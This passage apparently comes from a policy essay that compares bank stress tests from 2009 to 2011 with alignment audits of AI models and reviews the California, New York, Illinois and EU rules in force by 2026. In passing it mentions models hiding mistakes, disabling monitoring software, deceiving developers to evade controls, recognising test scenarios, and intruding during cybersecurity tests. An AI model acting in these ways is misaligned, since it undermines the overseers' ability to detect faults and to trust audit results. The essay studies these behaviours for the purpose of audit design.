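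Dudley warns against concluding too much from one episode, because the regulators were lucky. The banks earned more than people had expected, the economy began to look better in May, and investors were willing to buy new shares. The test also did not restore lending, which was still contracting a year later, according to Bernanke (2010) in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*.

### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

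In July 2010 the EBA's predecessor, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, published results for 91 banks. Seven fell below the pass mark, a Tier 1 ratio of 6 per cent, and had to raise a combined €3.5 billion, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *EU bank stress tests*.

The two Irish banks tested both passed. Allied Irish Banks passed on the assumption that it would raise a planned €7.4 billion by the end of the year, as RTÉ's *AIB & BoI pass European stress tests* noted at the time. According to the news site ForexLive, both banks revealed large shortfalls three months later that forced them to ask for state aid. In November, Ireland sought a rescue from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund.

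The Irish central bank then tested its banks again, relying heavily on loss forecasts from BlackRock, an outside investment firm (Central Bank of Ireland, *Financial Measures Programme*, 2011). The four remaining banks needed €24 billion more capital, including €13.3 billion for Allied Irish Banks and €5.2 billion for Bank of Ireland (Reuters, *Ireland says banks need 24 billion euros more capital*).

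The EBA ran the 2011 test with a stricter definition of capital. Based on their balance sheets at the end of 2010, 20 of the 90 banks fell below the 5 per cent pass mark, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. But the EBA let banks count capital they raised by the end of April 2011, and they raised about €50 billion, partly to prepare for the test. This was a real gain, and it left only eight banks below the mark, with a shortfall of €2.5 billion, according to the EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011).

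Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, was one of only 18 banks with a capital ratio above 10 per cent in the European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* (2011). Its ratio fell from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent. Less than three months later it was in serious trouble. Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports a European Commission spokesperson's reply that government debt markets had got worse since July. That is a weak defence, because the test was meant to show what would happen if things got worse. Bankia, a large Spanish bank, passed with 5.4 per cent and also needed a major restructuring within months. Without the capital it raised before the end of April, it would have had 4.0 per cent and failed.

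### What the European tests lacked

The adverse scenario left out what investors feared most, a default by a euro-area government. The EBA wrote that the scenario was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent one. It did mark down government bonds that banks held for trading, which cost them €10.5 billion, and it required extra provisions on bonds they meant to keep, but neither amounted to a default. A public body could hardly have published a scenario in which Greece defaulted while European governments were promising that it would pay. A common alignment audit run with government support could meet similar pressure, for example over a scenario in which officials ask a model to deceive the public.

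The EBA also depended on others for its data. National supervisors and the banks checked asset quality and models, and in its report the EBA disclaimed responsibility for errors in what they supplied. When a bank fell short, the EBA could only recommend that the bank's national supervisor ask for a plan. European governments had not agreed on a shared fund to support weak banks.

| | United States, 2009 | EU, 2010 | EU, 2011 |
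|---|---|---|---|
| **Banks tested** | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| **Banks that fell short** | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| **Capital to raise** | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| **Fall in growth below the baseline, in standard deviations** | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| **Common public backstop** | Yes | No | No |
| **Financial or bank shares over the next 160 days** | +19% | +2% | −22% |

The growth row comes from *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*. Standard deviations measure how much two-year growth normally varies, and by that measure the American scenario was the mildest of the three. We can't tell from the share prices whether the tests caused the difference, because Europe's debt crisis was getting worse throughout 2011.

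In December 2011 the EBA asked how much capital banks would need to reach a 9 per cent ratio. Two of its economists, writing on the policy site VoxEU, put the total at about €115 billion for 71 banks, including €30 billion already set aside for Greece. The July figure had been €2.5 billion. Most of the increase came from the higher target and a different treatment of government bonds, which shows how much the July figure had depended on the EBA's choices.

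Spain comes closest to a controlled comparison. In June 2012 it published a test by two outside consultancies that did not convince investors. In July it signed an agreement with other euro area governments that provided rescue money and a plan for the weak banks. It then published a more detailed test, and over the next six months the cost of insuring against a Spanish government default fell by 0.9 percentage points. The consultancies' independence had not been enough to convince investors without the money and the plan.

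Judging from these few cases, investors seem to trust a test when supervisors can demand the data, measure every bank in the same unit, and choose a severity that outsiders can check against the past. Investors also need to see that a failing bank has a remedy and will have to use it. Alignment audits in late 2026 are weak on all five counts.

### Access to the data

Bank supervisors have a legal right to banks' records, so in 2009 they could correct the banks' estimates. Outside auditors of AI models mostly work with what a developer agrees to show them. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments still use only public information and publicly available products. Readers usually can't tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

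Consent also affects which models an auditor sees. National authorities had some choice over which banks took part in the European tests, and this damaged confidence in the results. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found the same weakness in the 2018 test, which left out certain risky banks. If a common audit is voluntary, the developer with the most worrying model has the strongest reason not to take part.

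### A common unit

Banks lose money on mortgages, fraud and share trading for different reasons, but supervisors can add up the losses because they are all in dollars. They can then subtract the total from the bank's capital to work out how much more it needs.

Misalignment has no such unit. Suppose model A hides its mistakes in 4 per cent of audit runs and never disables the software that monitors it. Model B hides mistakes in 1 per cent of runs and disables the monitor in 0.1 per cent. If an auditor counts disabling the monitor as 20 times worse than hiding a mistake, the scores are:

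A = 4.0, B = 1.0 + 20 × 0.1 = 3.0

With a severity weight of 100, B's score is 11. The ranking flips at a weight of 30, and there is no agreed way to tell whether the right weight is above or below that.

Bank supervisors used an imperfect unit too. Bernanke acknowledged in 2009 that no single measure of capital was universally accepted, and regulators took the existing 6 per cent benchmark and added a 4 per cent test for common equity. Risk weights are also crude. AI auditors could likewise agree on a set of weights, publish it, and report each kind of misbehaviour separately for readers who disagree with the weights. But a developer still could not work out from the score how much of anything to add.

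### How severe is severe enough?

The 2009 scenario was a worse version of the professional forecast, with unemployment 1.5 percentage points higher. Dudley says the aim was an outcome with a 5 to 10 per cent chance. The results were then checked against history, and the projected loan losses, 9.1 per cent over two years, were higher than in any two-year period since 1920, including the early 1930s. Bernanke could also cite outside estimates above and below that figure. *Stress Testing Banks* (Bernanke, 2013) describes how the Federal Reserve later began to build its scenarios from past recessions.

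AI auditors have very little history of this kind. The intrusions by Claude models during cybersecurity tests are among the best-documented cases, and there are only a handful. Nobody can say how hard a simulated manager must press a model to break a rule for the pressure to count as a one-in-twenty event.

Records of real use could help auditors set the severity of their scenarios. An auditor could take a million real sessions, rank them by how strongly the situation tempted the model to misbehave, and turn the top 100 into scenarios. The scenarios would then have a known severity of one in 10,000, and the auditor could apply the same rule every year, as the Federal Reserve does with its 10 per cent floor for unemployment. This would work for situations that models already face, but it would be of little use for a future model with much more freedom to act, because there are no sessions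 to rank.

### What happens after a failure

Capital is a good remedy because it absorbs losses from any cause, including causes the scenario left out, and because anyone can check that a bank has it. A bank that raises $5 billion after a test about house prices is also better protected against losses from fraud.

An AI developer can retrain a model, restrict what it may do, or withhold it. A retrained model needs another test with new scenarios, in case it has only learned to pass the old ones. Restrictions are the closest equivalent to bank capital because they protect against many faults at once. For example, a model that can't reach the internet can't break into other companies' computers, whatever its motives. Restrictions also make a model less useful, which is why developers keep loosening them. Withholding the model is the surest remedy and the most expensive.

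The remedy also has to be hard to meet without fixing the problem. A bank can improve its capital ratio by shrinking its loans. Similarly, a developer that must halve the rate at which its model hides mistakes could train it to decline most bookkeeping tasks. The rate per conversation would fall, but the model would be no more honest about the work it still accepted.

Dudley's explanation of why banks would not raise capital on their own applies quite well to AI. A developer that delays a model after a bad audit loses customers to rivals that may have the same fault and have not looked for it. If every developer took the same audit in the same week, with the same consequence for failing, none would lose customers by being the only honest one. This is probably the best argument for a common, binding audit, and it concerns competition more than measurement.

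An audit can have consequences without a regulator imposing them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and insurers to say clearly whether they cover AI risks. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body with government-approved standards that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. But none of these proposals sets a deadline like the one in the 2009 bank stress test, which required banks that fell short to have the money in place by 9 November.

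### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so when an alignment audit catches a model lying to its developer, the developer does not have to report it on that ground.

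New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. The state has put the office that will oversee these developers in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

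Illinois goes furthest of the three states. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Independent audits need not be common to all developers, so customers may still be unable to compare two developers' results.

These state laws rely on frameworks that developers write for themselves. A bank under such a law would choose its own scenario and pass mark, and the supervisor would check that it had done what it said. This is still useful, because a company that publishes a promise can be caught breaking it.

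The EU's AI Act gives regulators powers closer to a bank supervisor's. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and test the model adversarially, using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Its AI Office can evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including to the source code. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

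The EU has a legal way to get the data and a strong remedy, but it has no common set of alignment scenarios and no score that triggers the remedy. The AI Office can step in when a developer's information is insufficient or when there are signs of systemic risk. That power is closer to an investigation than to a yearly test of every company.

### Audits that inform without binding

A test can be useful without any of this. The Federal Reserve's exploratory scenarios set no capital requirement, and Barr would remove the requirement from the main test too. Dudley also sees value in tests that the banks run themselves, because a supervisor who always does the calculation never finds out whether the banks can do it.

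The 2011 European stress test is a warning about relying on information alone. The EBA published more about banks' capital and exposures than anyone had before, enough for an analyst to estimate what a Greek default would cost each bank. But the disclosure did not strengthen weak banks, and it came with no money to strengthen them.

An AI audit with no legal force is useful only if its readers can act on it. A hospital group choosing between two models can refuse the worse one, and a government department can do the same on a larger scale. Both can use a common audit, provided they can see how much assurance supports each score. People who use a free chatbot have less leverage, and people harmed by a model they never chose have none.

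AI audits do have the advantage of speed over bank stress tests. The 2009 test took ten weeks, and by the end of that year supervisors could say only that loan losses had reached about 40 per cent of their two-year estimate. An auditor can rerun an automated audit overnight, try a harsher version the next day, and correct a bad scenario before anyone has relied on it for long. AI auditors might therefore refine a convention about weights or severity in a few months, while bank supervisors would need ten annual tests.

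Repeating audits helps keep their results up to date. Brundage and colleagues want reviews after every major release or serious incident, as well as periodic ones. If a developer releases six models a year and an auditor looks at them only in January, the public may use five of them before any independent auditor has seen them. Repetition does not help when a model recognises a test scenario, because the model will give the same misleading answer every time. Nor does it give an auditor access that a developer has refused.
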